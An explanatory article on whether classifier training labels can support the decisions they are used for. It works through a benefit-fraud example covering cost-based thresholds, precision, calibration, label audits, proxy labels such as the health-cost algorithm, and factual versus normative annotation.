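# When an AI system's training data falls short of the judgment it is used to make

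## Labels, classifiers and the standard a decision requires

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into categories, such as spam or not spam, or tumour or no tumour. To build a modern classifier, developers collect past examples with an answer attached to each, then run a procedure that adjusts the model until its own answers come close to the attached ones. They don't write the sorting rules themselves. An attached answer is called a label, and the person or model that assigns it is an annotator. Many labels were never deliberately assigned by an annotator. For example, an official may have closed a file with a code that a developer used as a label years later.

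Roughly speaking, the model takes in the recorded facts of a case, such as a claimant's declared income or time spent at an address, gives each a weight, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. The training procedure compares the score with the label, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for no fraud, and shifts the weights a little to narrow the gap. After many passes over many examples, cases that resemble those labelled 1 get high scores. The procedure compares the score only with the label, so the weights shift to match the label even if it is wrong or accurately records something other than fraud.

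Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold, the score at or above which the system acts. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, and a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. People often use the software's default threshold without thinking about it. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, explains that the library's default is 0.5 and that this is "most likely not optimal" for the task at hand.

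Each decision then ends in one of four ways. The system flags a fraudulent claim (a true positive) or misses it (a false negative); it flags an honest claim (a false positive) or leaves it alone (a true negative). Three ratios that describe these results are easy to mix up. Prevalence is the share of all cases that truly have the condition. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the condition that the system wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that truly have the condition. When honest claims far outnumber fraudulent ones, a system with a very low false positive rate can still have very low precision, because a small fraction of the honest claims can make up most of the flagged ones.

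### Two ways for labels to fall short

A mismatch exists when the labels cannot support the judgment that people use the classifier to make. This can happen in two ways. The labels may contain too many errors, for example because clerks hurried or files were incomplete, even though labels that followed the instructions perfectly would be good enough for the decision. Or the instructions may have annotators answer a different question from the one that matters for the decision, in which case the labels would mislead even if every annotator followed the instructions perfectly.

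Error-prone labels and labels collected for a different question need different remedies. More careful annotators, or several annotators per case, can correct error-prone labels, and scattered mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples. More care cannot fix labels collected for a different question, because it only makes them more accurate for that question.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most state benefits in Britain, estimates its losses each year by reviewing a random sample of claims, 13,043 of them for 2025-26. Reviewers classify each overpayment as fraud, claimant error or official error. According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), a suspicion of intent is enough for a reviewer to record fraud. A criminal investigator must gather proof beyond reasonable doubt. Reviewers also record fraud when a claimant stops engaging with the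 review after the first contact. The category therefore does not separate claimants who will have had something to hide from those who may have found work, fallen ill or ignored a letter.

These statistics estimate money lost, and the rule about claimants who don't respond is a reasonable convention for that purpose. But it affects the estimates considerably. DWP recently began to remove the assumed fraud when a Universal Credit claimant later supplies the missing evidence, and that change alone cut the previous year's fraud figure by £130 million. A developer who trained a classifier on these reviews to decide whom to prosecute would be using labels made for a different purpose, however diligent the reviewers were. DWP warns readers not to compare the estimates directly with figures on investigations and convictions.

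If the developer had only a record of which claims the department had overpaid, that looser label would do worse. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) splits the year's overpayments into £6.8 billion of fraud, £2.0 billion of claimant error and £1.1 billion of official error. Nearly a third of the overpaid money therefore went to people whom the department did not suspect of deceit, and officials' mistakes accounted for over a tenth of the total.

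The same problem occurs outside benefits. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes an American health programme whose algorithm used patients' past care costs to estimate their need for care, and so favoured white patients over equally ill Black ones. The article also describes an experiment in which classifiers were harsher when trained on labels from annotators who only described a feature ("short skirt") than when trained on labels from annotators who judged whether the rule had been broken.

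### Writing the standard down

Labels can only be judged adequate or inadequate against the standard the decision requires, so someone has to write down that standard before assessing the data. It should state what the decision must get right, how certain it must be, and how often each kind of error is acceptable. In fraud detection, officials tend to skip this step because they assume everyone already knows what fraud is.

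Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, advise anyone planning such a system to ask first whether the institution should distinguish between people at all. A lottery or a simple queue treats everyone alike, and it may be the better choice when the available measures of merit or guilt are very noisy. A benefits office could check claims at random, as DWP's statisticians do. If it wants to pick people out, it needs to define what Bambauer and Zarsky call the "ultimate goal", a quality that nobody can observe directly. In their example of drunk driving, the law cares about impairment but the police measure alcohol in breath or blood, which is a slightly inaccurate guide to impairment for some drivers. Most people accept that gap. Writing the concept down first makes it possible to see how wide the gap is. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, likewise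 recommend defining the concept explicitly before devising an instrument to measure it, for labelling in general.

An office that wants to stop payments to fraudulent claimants might define them as people who knowingly gave false information or hid a change of circumstances, and received money that was not due. The difficult word is "knowingly", which excludes people who were confused, badly advised or victims of official error.

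American food benefits have a written standard for the evidence that a competent human decider would need. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2005), a state agency should start proceedings to disqualify someone when it has enough documentary evidence that the person broke the rules intentionally. Rhode Island EOHHS, the state's health and human services office, stated in a hearing decision that the agency must then hold a hearing and establish whether there is clear and convincing evidence of an intentional violation.

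Writing down the evidence a judgment requires exposes a problem that better labels cannot fix. If a careful official could not judge intent without the claimant's own account, a classifier given only declared income and address history lacks the evidence to judge it. The classifier may still find claims that resemble past frauds, but that resemblance only justifies asking the claimant a question.

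Anyone who wants a threshold must also turn "clear and convincing" into a number. That requires the remaining parts of the standard: the cost of each kind of error and the error rates that the office can tolerate. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, an early and influential treatment of the subject, counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs, as well as money. Elkan advises measuring every cost from one fixed baseline, the state of things before the decision, because people easily measure a missed opportunity from one baseline and an actual loss from another.

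### From costs to a threshold

Once the costs are on paper, the threshold follows by a short derivation. Let p be the probability that a given claim is fraudulent. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, acting against an honest claimant, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, leaving a fraudulent claim alone. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the office acts, it does harm only when the claimant is honest, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is at least as good as leaving the claim alone when

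(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that the threshold is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad, so using 0.5 by default implies that they are. If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 19 / (19 + 1), or 0.95.

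Conversely, a threshold t implies that a false positive is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a miss. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) applies this relation to medical decisions. A threshold of 0.8 implies a ratio of 4 to 1, and one of 0.99 implies 99 to 1. An office that picks a threshold for accusations therefore sets this ratio, even if it declines to say how bad a false accusation is.

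A decision about fraud does not always require a high probability of fraud. Elkan takes the case of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Wrongly refusing a payment annoys the customer, which Elkan counts, for illustration, as a $20 cost. The bank gains $20 by rightly refusing a payment, earns 2% of the price by approving an honest purchase, and loses the whole price by approving a fraudulent one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, so it should refuse many payments that are almost certainly honest. Refusing benefit payments that a claimant needs for rent does much greater harm, so the threshold moves from 4% towards 95%, even though both decisions are about fraud.

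The harm from a wrong decision also varies from claim to claim. Stopping payments to someone with savings does less harm than stopping them to someone without any, and a small fraud costs the public less than a large one, so strictly each claim has its own threshold. A single ratio of 19 to 1 is a simplification, but an office can at least state it in public and defend it.

A cost-based threshold works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, and in practice they often aren't. Calibrated scores match observed frequencies, so about 95% of the claims scored at 0.95, for example, are fraudulent. *To do or not to do* (2021) states this requirement explicitly and notes that scores that only rank cases correctly are not enough.

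A classifier's scores can be miscalibrated even when every label is correct. Because fraud is rare, developers often train on a set in which half of the examples are fraudulent, which makes the scores too high for the real population. Elkan shows how to correct them when only the prevalence has changed. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 when fraudulent and honest claims are equally common. If only one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, to 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16%. An office that read the raw score as a probability would be nearly certain of fraud when about five in six of these claimants were honest.

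### A million benefit claims

This example and its numbers are invented. An office pays 1,000,000 benefit claims, of which 10,000 (1%) are fraudulent and 990,000 are honest. (The real British figure is of similar size. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026), a record of parliamentary proceedings, overpayments due to fraud are 2.2% of benefit spending. That is a share of money, not of claims, so it can't directly replace the 1%.) The office has a classifier that catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It proposes to stop paying everyone the classifier flags.

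A classifier with those figures flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 honest claims, or 1%. Its precision is therefore 48%, which means that more than half of the 18,900 claimants who lose their payments have done nothing wrong.

Suppose the written standard requires 95% precision, meaning that 95% of the claims the classifier flags must be fraudulent. If it still catches 9,000 fraudulent claims, it can wrongly flag only about 474 of the 990,000 honest claimants. That is a false positive rate of about 0.048%, roughly a twentieth of the classifier's actual rate.

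| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.048% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 9,900 | 474 |
| Honest claims left alone | 980,100 | 989,526 |
| Precision | 48% | 95% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would have hidden the problem. The classifier with the 1% false positive rate gets about 98.9% of claims right, slightly fewer than the roughly 99% that a program would get right by never flagging anybody. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove that ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to treating both errors as equally bad. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common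 measure for classifiers of this kind, and more than half of the papers used it. An office that compares vendors' classifiers by accuracy is weighing the two errors equally, which hardly any office would choose to do.

At the cost ratio of 19 to 1, a missed fraud counts as one unit and a wrongly stopped payment as 19. Without a classifier, the office misses all 10,000 frauds, at a cost of 10,000 units. With the classifier, it misses 1,000 frauds and wrongly stops 9,900 payments, at a cost of 189,100 units. That is nearly 19 times the cost of having no classifier, so by its own standard the office would do better to switch it off.

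### One claim and the whole pile

So far, 95% has referred to two different requirements, a threshold for a single claim and a precision over all flagged claims. Even the weakest flagged claim must meet the threshold, but precision is an average, so stronger claims can make up for flagged claims that fall below 95%.

Suppose an office flags 10,000 claims, of which 8,000 each have a 99% probability of being fraudulent and 2,000 have a 79% probability. On average, 7,920 claims in the stronger group and 1,580 in the weaker group will be fraudulent, 9,500 in all, so precision is 95%. Yet the office should not stop payments to the weaker group, because doing so would affect 420 honest people on average, a loss of 7,980 units, to avoid 1,580 units of missed fraud.

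The classifier's net benefit is zero, because it loses 6,400 units on the weak group and gains 6,400 on the strong group (7,920 units of fraud stopped, less 19 units for each of the 80 honest people flagged). Whenever a false accusation does 19 times as much harm as a miss, a system with 95% precision does as much harm as good. The improved column of the table, with its 474 wrongly flagged people, is therefore also no better than having no classifier. If an office applies the 0.95 threshold to each claim, and the scores are calibrated, its precision will be above 95%, because every flagged claim has at least a 95% chance of being fraudulent.

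Precision is still useful as a requirement because an inspector can check it by drawing a sample of flagged claims, investigating them properly and counting how many were flagged correctly. The inspector can't check a probability of 0.95 by looking at a single claimant. A sensible standard therefore includes both a probability threshold, because each claimant deserves a decision based on the strength of their own case, and tolerated error rates across all claims, to catch an office whose scores are not accurate probabilities.

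### Sorting a queue and stopping a payment

Suppose the office drops the plan to stop payments and uses the same classifier, trained on the same labels, to decide which claims its investigators open first. Of 18,900 claims drawn at random, about 189 would be fraudulent, compared with 9,000 of the 18,900 that the classifier flags. Investigators who work from the flagged list would find fraud in almost half the files they open, instead of about one in a hundred, so the classifier is useful for this purpose.

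A false positive now means some hours of an investigator's time and an unwelcome phone call, rather than a lost income. If missing a fraud is four times as bad as wasting a review, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the flagged list, at 48% precision, is well worth working through. The office also needs something different from the score. Investigators have time for a fixed number of files, so they take the highest scores until the time runs out. Flores and colleagues class this as a "top-K" decision, in which a fixed quota links the cases to one another, and distinguish it from decisions that an office can make one by one. The queue only requires that fraudulent claims tend to score above honest ones. The order of the files doesn't depend on whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of fraud.

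Labels can also be adequate for choosing which claims to review but inadequate for stopping payments. Suppose the office's labels record whether an official once suspected fraud, and investigators who follow up ten such suspicions confirm six. A classifier that reproduced the suspicions perfectly would be right about fraud in 60% of the claims it flagged. That is good enough for deciding whose file to open, because the review queue is meant to hold claims that an experienced official would want to look at more closely. It is not good enough for stopping payments at 95% certainty. Raising the threshold would not help, because even a perfect score only indicates certainty that an official would have suspected fraud. Whether a dataset is fit for use therefore depends on the decision it will support, and cannot be judged by inspecting the dataset alone.

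This defence of the queue holds only while being in it does little harm to an honest person. In its sample reviews, DWP suspends payment to a claimant who does not engage, and then terminates the claim. If an office treated its queue the same way, a place near the top would already be a step towards losing the money, and the low threshold would no longer be justified. Systematic errors would also put the same sort of person at the top every time, a harm that is not measured by counting wasted hours.

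### What "correct" refers to

The invented example stipulates that exactly 10,000 claims were fraudulent, but a real office does not know the true number. To find out how many frauds its classifier catches, it must compare the classifier's output with a set of answers it has agreed to treat as correct, called the reference standard. Machine-learning researchers usually call this the "ground truth", which suggests that the answers are discovered rather than agreed on.

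Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is a human construction, the outcome of choices about which sources count, which categories exist and who settles doubtful cases. Their examples from planetary science are the most persuasive, because the surface of Mars seems free of human convention. In one example, researchers trained a classifier to sort the terrain into 14 types and got 74% accuracy. They then relabelled the same pixels with 5 coarser types, and a new classifier reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. A planner choosing a landing site for a rover may need a distinction that is missing from the coarser map.

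Another group catalogued fresh impact craters, and counted a crater as fresh only if they had images from before and after the impact. They will have labelled some new craters "not fresh" because no spacecraft had photographed the site before the impact. Benefit records have the same weakness, because a claim that no one reviewed is recorded as honest.

Choices of this kind also become invisible to people who later use the data. A widely used dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its compiler grouped species of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, which is sensible for deciding what to eat, but the dataset no longer shows which species those were. Researchers have treated the two categories as fact ever since. Losing track of such choices can have serious consequences. Högberg and colleagues cite a case in which undocumented processing had made a set of medical scans artificially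 easy, and performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans.

They respond to possible objections by arguing that even good datasets do not simply represent natural facts, because other choices would have produced other datasets. Medical experts do not work like neutral instruments either, since they disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. Collecting more data would not remove the choices. They also argue that documenting all this is worth the work, despite the complaint that it is a burden.

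The replies show that a dataset is not a mirror of nature, but they do not show that there are no facts for it to get wrong. A dataset can be constructed without being arbitrary. Whether a claimant's partner had moved in by March does not depend on anyone's labelling scheme. Harvey and colleagues, who also regard ground truth as often unknown or contested, point out that a photograph of a tree labelled "strawberry" is mislabelled even if nobody knows the tree's species. Some labels are wrong under any reasonable scheme. The contestable part is usually the category, such as how much a claimant must understand for a false statement to count as a knowing one, or what to record when the claimant never replies.

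A "correct" output is one that agrees with a particular reference standard, and the word means little until one knows how people made that standard. The International Organization for Standardization, as Bambauer and Zarsky quote it, defines accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true", so even the official definition allows accuracy to be measured against an accepted standard. Högberg and colleagues propose the term "situated reliability" for a model that is reliable in one context but may not be in another. They recommend building more than one reference standard for the same problem and comparing the results.

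The benefits office would then say that its classifier flags 90% of the claims its reviewers recorded as fraud, given the evidence they had and the rules they followed, rather than that it "catches 90% of fraud". If those rules count an unanswered letter as fraud, the classifier may reach part of that 90% by predicting who will not reply.

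## Finding out what the training labels record

Developers often receive training data as a table with a column of answers and almost no information about how anyone arrived at them. In the benefits office, the column might be called "fraud" and contain a 1 or a 0 for each past claim. A label audit establishes what a 1 means and what a 0 means, which is often harder to find out. The auditor should do this before anyone trains a classifier. Once a classifier exists, people want to talk about its accuracy, which they usually measure against the same unexamined column.

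A practical way to begin is to pull a few dozen files, some labelled 1 and some 0, and reconstruct how each got its label.

### Tracing a label to its source

The auditor needs to know who assigned the label and what question that person was answering. An investigator may have decided whether a claimant deceived the office. A clerk may only have picked a closing code that let her finish with the file. A program may have entered a 1 whenever two databases disagreed about someone's income. These labels all look the same in the column. The auditor should also ask for the form or manual that was in force at the time, because the rules change. DWP, for example, recently changed how it treats claimants who later supply missing evidence, so "fraud" recorded under the old rule doesn't mean the same thing as "fraud" recorded under the new one.

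The purpose of the record also matters. Hospitals record billing codes to get paid, for example, and one company trained a model to predict sepsis on such codes. Even annotators a developer hires for the job may not know what their labels are for. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts on software for driver assistance and self-driving cars, and sorted the labelling problems they described into 18 types. Several of these are not the annotator's fault, such as ambiguous instructions, rare situations that the guidelines left out, and annotators not being told the purpose of the work. One interviewee recalled doubts over whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. An annotator who knows that the car may have to brake for that person has some basis for deciding. An auditor can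 use the 18 types as a checklist, but Saeeda and colleagues dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer, so the list could omit a rare problem that causes accidents.

The auditor also has to find out what the annotator could see and compare it with what the classifier will see. An investigator who interviewed the claimant may have correctly recorded fraud based on evidence that never reaches the classifier. A clerk who saw only a mismatch between databases could not have judged intent. Preparing the data can also remove information. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had hired people online to judge how clear websites' terms of service were. Leaving the web formatting code in made the text hard to read, but stripping it out also removed the bold type and font sizes, which affect how clear the terms are.

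Deciding what counts as one case can be just as awkward. Another interviewee labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and her team chose long passages because annotators agreed more often about them. If a lawyer made the same remark three times in one passage, it counted once, although the interviewee thought that repetition affects listeners. In the benefits office, someone overpaid for six months might be counted as one fraud or as six.

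If several people labelled each case, the auditor should ask for their individual answers and for the rule that combined them. After a majority vote, a case that split annotators three to two looks the same as one on which all five agreed. Some researchers in Harvey and colleagues' study believed cases in their data were truly ambiguous, but they recorded a single answer because the next step of the project needed one.

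Finally, the annotators may have checked labels suggested by a model instead of producing their own. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes a shift toward this practice. Checkers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more work, so "reviewed by a human" is weaker evidence than it sounds. A benefits office whose reviewers see a "possible fraud" flag before they open a file could measure the effect by hiding the flag from half of the reviewers.

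### Cases that nobody investigated

Claims that nobody reviewed usually enter the training data as honest, and the damage this does is easy to underestimate.

Suppose the million claims come equally from two regions, north and south, and 1% are fraudulent in each, or 5,000 per region. The investigators work in the north, so they open 20% of northern claims and only 5% of southern ones, chosen at random. They recognise every fraud they open, and so find 1,000 in the north and 250 in the south. If the developer labels all the other claims honest, those labels will be wrong for the 8,750 frauds that nobody opened, and the recorded fraud rate will be 0.2% in the north and 0.05% in the south. A classifier trained on these labels will treat northern claimants as four times as likely to commit fraud, although the true rates are the same.

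Leaving out the unopened claims would fix the problem in this example. The investigators found fraud in 1,000 of the 100,000 northern claims they opened and in 250 of the 25,000 southern ones, which is 1% in both regions. But this works only because they chose claims at random within each region. Real investigators open claims that look suspicious to them, so the opened claims contain far more fraud than the rest, but very little fraud of any kind that investigators don't know to look for. No statistical treatment of the labels can recover a type of fraud that appears nowhere in them.

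Investigating some claims at random does help. If the office opened 5,000 random claims, it would expect to find about 50 frauds, which would put the true rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.3%. Managers will dislike this, because the same investigators could find thousands of frauds by working through the classifier's list. An easier first step is to replace the 1 or 0 label with three outcomes: fraud found, investigated and cleared, and never investigated.

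### Annotation as measurement

Drawing on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers, Harvey and colleagues argue that annotation is a form of measurement and that people should examine it as social scientists examine a survey or a test. They divide measurement into four stages. The first, systematization, defines the concept explicitly. Operationalization turns the definition into an instrument, such as a form or a set of guidelines. Annotators then apply the instrument to cases. In the last stage, interrogation, someone checks whether the results are reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement would give the same answers, and valid, meaning that the labels capture the intended concept.

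For benefit fraud, systematization produces a definition of fraud as knowingly giving false information. The reviewer's form is the instrument, and it may well be the weak point if it has no question about what the claimant knew.

Harvey and colleagues also distinguish five reasons why a label can be wrong. The examples from the benefits office in this table are invented.

| Source of trouble | Example | Remedy |
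|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator did not follow the instructions | A tired reviewer ticks "fraud" without reading the last page | Retrain annotators, give them feedback, or drop the careless ones |
| Ambiguity: the instructions do not settle the answer | The manual is silent on whether a lodger's rent is income | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Impossibility: the case itself does not contain enough information | The file has no statement from the claimant, so nobody can judge intent | Prepare the data differently, or remove the case |
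| Subjectivity: the answer depends on the annotator's values or assumptions | Reviewers differ on how much a confused claimant should have understood | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Annotator identity: the wrong kind of annotator did the work | A contractor uses a language model where the office wanted officials' own judgments | Remove those annotators' labels |

People who manage annotators often assume that every problem is an annotator's error. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who saw low agreement, concluded that their workers were careless, and refused to pay large numbers of them. If ambiguous instructions caused the disagreement, new workers given the same instructions will disagree just as much.

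Two inexpensive checks help tell the causes apart. One is to add a "cannot tell from this file" option, so that reviewers can mark the cases that are impossible to judge. The other is to give the same reviewer the same file again some weeks later. If she repeats her own answer but differs from a colleague, she probably has a settled view of her own, but if she contradicts herself, she was guessing or made a slip. Hardly anyone does this second check. Only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics research reported it, and researchers have not agreed on how long to wait between the two rounds.

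The scheme has some minor problems. Harvey and colleagues prescribe the same remedies for ambiguity and subjectivity, so separating those two seems to matter less in practice than separating both from error. Removing impossible cases cleans up the dataset, but the classifier will still be given such cases in use. When people disagree because their values differ, rewriting the instructions means choosing whose values count. Munir and colleagues object to treating this kind of disagreement as noise and would rather keep the range of answers. A benefits office can record the range, but it must either pay a claim or refuse it, so it eventually has to choose one answer and say who chose it.

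The evidence for the scheme is also limited. All ten interviewees were researchers based in North America, and the study did not test whether teams that diagnose their labels this way end up with better labels. The case for the scheme rests mostly on the reasoning, which seems sound, that a remedy aimed at the wrong cause won't work.

### Why agreement does not show validity

Agreement is how often annotators give the same case the same label. It is the most popular measure of label quality, largely because calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

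For rare conditions the raw figure is close to meaningless. Imagine two reviewers who each pick one claim in a hundred at random and call it fraud. They agree on 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 of the claims, or about 98%, without having read any. Statisticians therefore correct for chance. The best-known correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share that chance alone would produce. For the two random reviewers both are 98%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. Kappa has plenty of rivals (Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures, many of them mathematically equivalent), and nobody has established what value is good enough.

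But even a kappa of 1 would not show that the labels are valid. Suppose the manual follows DWP's convention and has reviewers record fraud when a claimant stops replying. Two careful reviewers will agree on all of the next 100 such claimants. If 40 of them had an innocent reason for not replying, both reviewers will have mislabelled the same 40. Several of the researchers in Harvey and colleagues' study knew that high agreement doesn't imply correct labels, but they calculated agreement anyway because outsiders expect to see it.

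To test validity, an auditor needs evidence from outside the labelling process. She can compare the labels with another trustworthy measure of something related, such as how many "fraud" decisions survived an appeal. She can also check whether the labels contain information they shouldn't. In some widely used language datasets, researchers could predict which annotator had written an example, which suggests that the data partly record the annotators' habits. The benefits office has the same problem if the reviewer's name predicts "fraud" better than anything about the claimant does.

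Some interviewees took the more convenient view that labels are valid if they can be used to train an accurate model. This reasoning is circular if accuracy means agreement with the same labels. The American health algorithm that used cost to estimate need shows how badly it can mislead.

### Cost of care in place of need for care

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost was a proxy label for need, meaning a recorded quantity used in place of the thing of interest. It is a convenient proxy because every bill is already on file, in dollars, and sick people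 generally cost more to treat than healthy ones.

Cost also depends on whether a sick person gets treated. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients are more likely to seek treatment, and so incur higher costs, than equally sick patients from racial minorities. In a hypothetical example, two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly still ranks the first patient well above the second. If the programme admits people with predicted costs above $8,000, the second patient won't qualify until he gets considerably sicker or starts getting more care.

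Checking the predictions against the bills would not have revealed the problem, because models of this kind predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the health of patients to whom the algorithm had given the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker than the white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

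*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional test of validity, because cost is a reliable, well-measured indicator of how much care people use. That is true if the concept being tested is use of care. But if someone had written down "need" as the concept, a conventional test could have compared cost with a direct measure of illness, group by group, which is essentially how the problem was exposed. The Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) accordingly tells auditors to start from the ideal target. An article from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, calls the gap between the ideal target and the actual one "label choice bias".

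The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. They then worked together on a new label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that this cut the bias by 86% by one measure, without changing the general method. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84%. The rise to 46.5% is a separate result, which describes what would happen if the disparity disappeared.

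It is less clear how far the finding extends. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports the researchers' warning that they had studied only one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's check partly addresses that concern for this product. It doesn't show how large the gap is in other companies' products, though the same question should apply to any that predict cost.

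Answering this question need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible labels for the same problem. The researchers report that data from 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available, were enough to identify the least biased label.

Counting chronic conditions gives a better label, but it still doesn't measure how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare state the assumption behind it, that those with the greatest needs will benefit the most. Some very sick patients may be beyond the help that a care coordinator can offer, while others with fewer illnesses might gain a lot from it. The benefits office should be just as suspicious of a label such as "money recovered", which would train a classifier to find people from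 whom money is easy to collect.

### Asking about the facts and asking about the rule

The difference between cost and need is obvious once somebody points it out. A mismatch is harder to see when a rule seems to depend on only a few visible facts. If a dress code bans short skirts, for example, it looks safe to have annotators record which skirts are short and let a program apply the ban.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether it is safe. This is the experiment with the short skirts that Scientific American described. They invented four rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule listed three features, any one of which broke it. For instance, a school meal broke the rule if it was high in sugar, contained a significant amount of fried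 food, or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people label each one in each condition, giving 40,000 judgments per condition.

In the first condition, annotators did not see the rule. They produced factual labels, which record whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation whenever an annotator ticked any of them. In the second condition, annotators read the rule and produced normative labels, which record whether the image or comment broke it. They then ticked the features that justified their decision. Logically, the two procedures should give the same results.

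Under all four rules, labels from people who only described features led to more violations, on average, than labels from people who also judged violations. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Annotators were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features when they had to judge a violation as well.

Balagopalan and colleagues then tested each image or comment separately. The share on which the two groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals, and it was 63% among meals that the first group had found hard to agree on. The figure for comments deserves some caution, because at the usual 5% significance level, which the researchers used, up to one case in twenty can appear significant by chance. The shift in the average across all 2,000 comments is better evidence.

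The researchers ran a third condition to test whether the gap arose because people who saw the rule knew more about the situation. In this condition, annotators described features but also learned the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or a school. A significant gap remained under all four rules. It also made little difference whether annotators judged the violation before or after listing the features, or whether they were asked about breaking the rule or complying with it.

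The researchers suggest that people gave close calls the benefit of the doubt because wrongly finding a violation may harm the skirt's owner, whereas misdescribing the skirt is just a factual mistake. The experiment does not establish this. If the explanation is correct, annotators who judge violations use a different threshold from annotators who describe features. They set it themselves, based on an unrecorded weighting of how bad it is to find a violation wrongly and how bad it is to miss one.

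The gap also appeared in classifiers. The team trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them all on unseen normative labels. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations under every rule. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20% to 40% label noise (wrong labels) to the training data, or from throwing away 50% to 95% of the examples. Developers put a lot of effort into choosing models, but on comments the choice of question for labelers mattered more. Replacing factual labels with normative ones improved accuracy by about 5.5%, while replacing a small language model with a larger one improved it by about 2%, though results on comments varied a good deal between runs.

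The experiment has limits. The annotators were crowd workers in the United States and Canada, judging rules that had no consequences for anyone. The researchers picked images and comments in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so close calls were probably more common than in ordinary life. The models, ResNet-50 and ALBERT, are old, but that may matter less than it seems, because the gap first appeared in people's answers, and any model that faithfully reproduces its labels will reproduce the gap. A more serious limit for the benefits office is that the researchers deliberately avoided features that depend on someone's state of mind. "Knowingly" is such a feature, so the experiment doesn't estimate how large the gap would be for fraud.

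The lenient answers may not have been the right ones. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgment as the target because such a system is meant to reproduce human judgment. They admit it is an open question whether people should establish the facts first and then apply the rule, or judge first and give reasons afterwards. An office that thinks its officials are too lenient might prefer the stricter labels. It should then say that it is making the rule stricter, and not present the result as an automated version of what officials already do.

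An auditor should obtain the exact wording that annotators saw, and be suspicious if a program later used their descriptions to label violations. Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to disclose this wording routinely. They also advise anyone who buys a classifier to test it, at a minimum, on direct judgments collected for the setting where it will be used. Their own labels for all four rules cost about $24,000.

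### Relabelling a small sample

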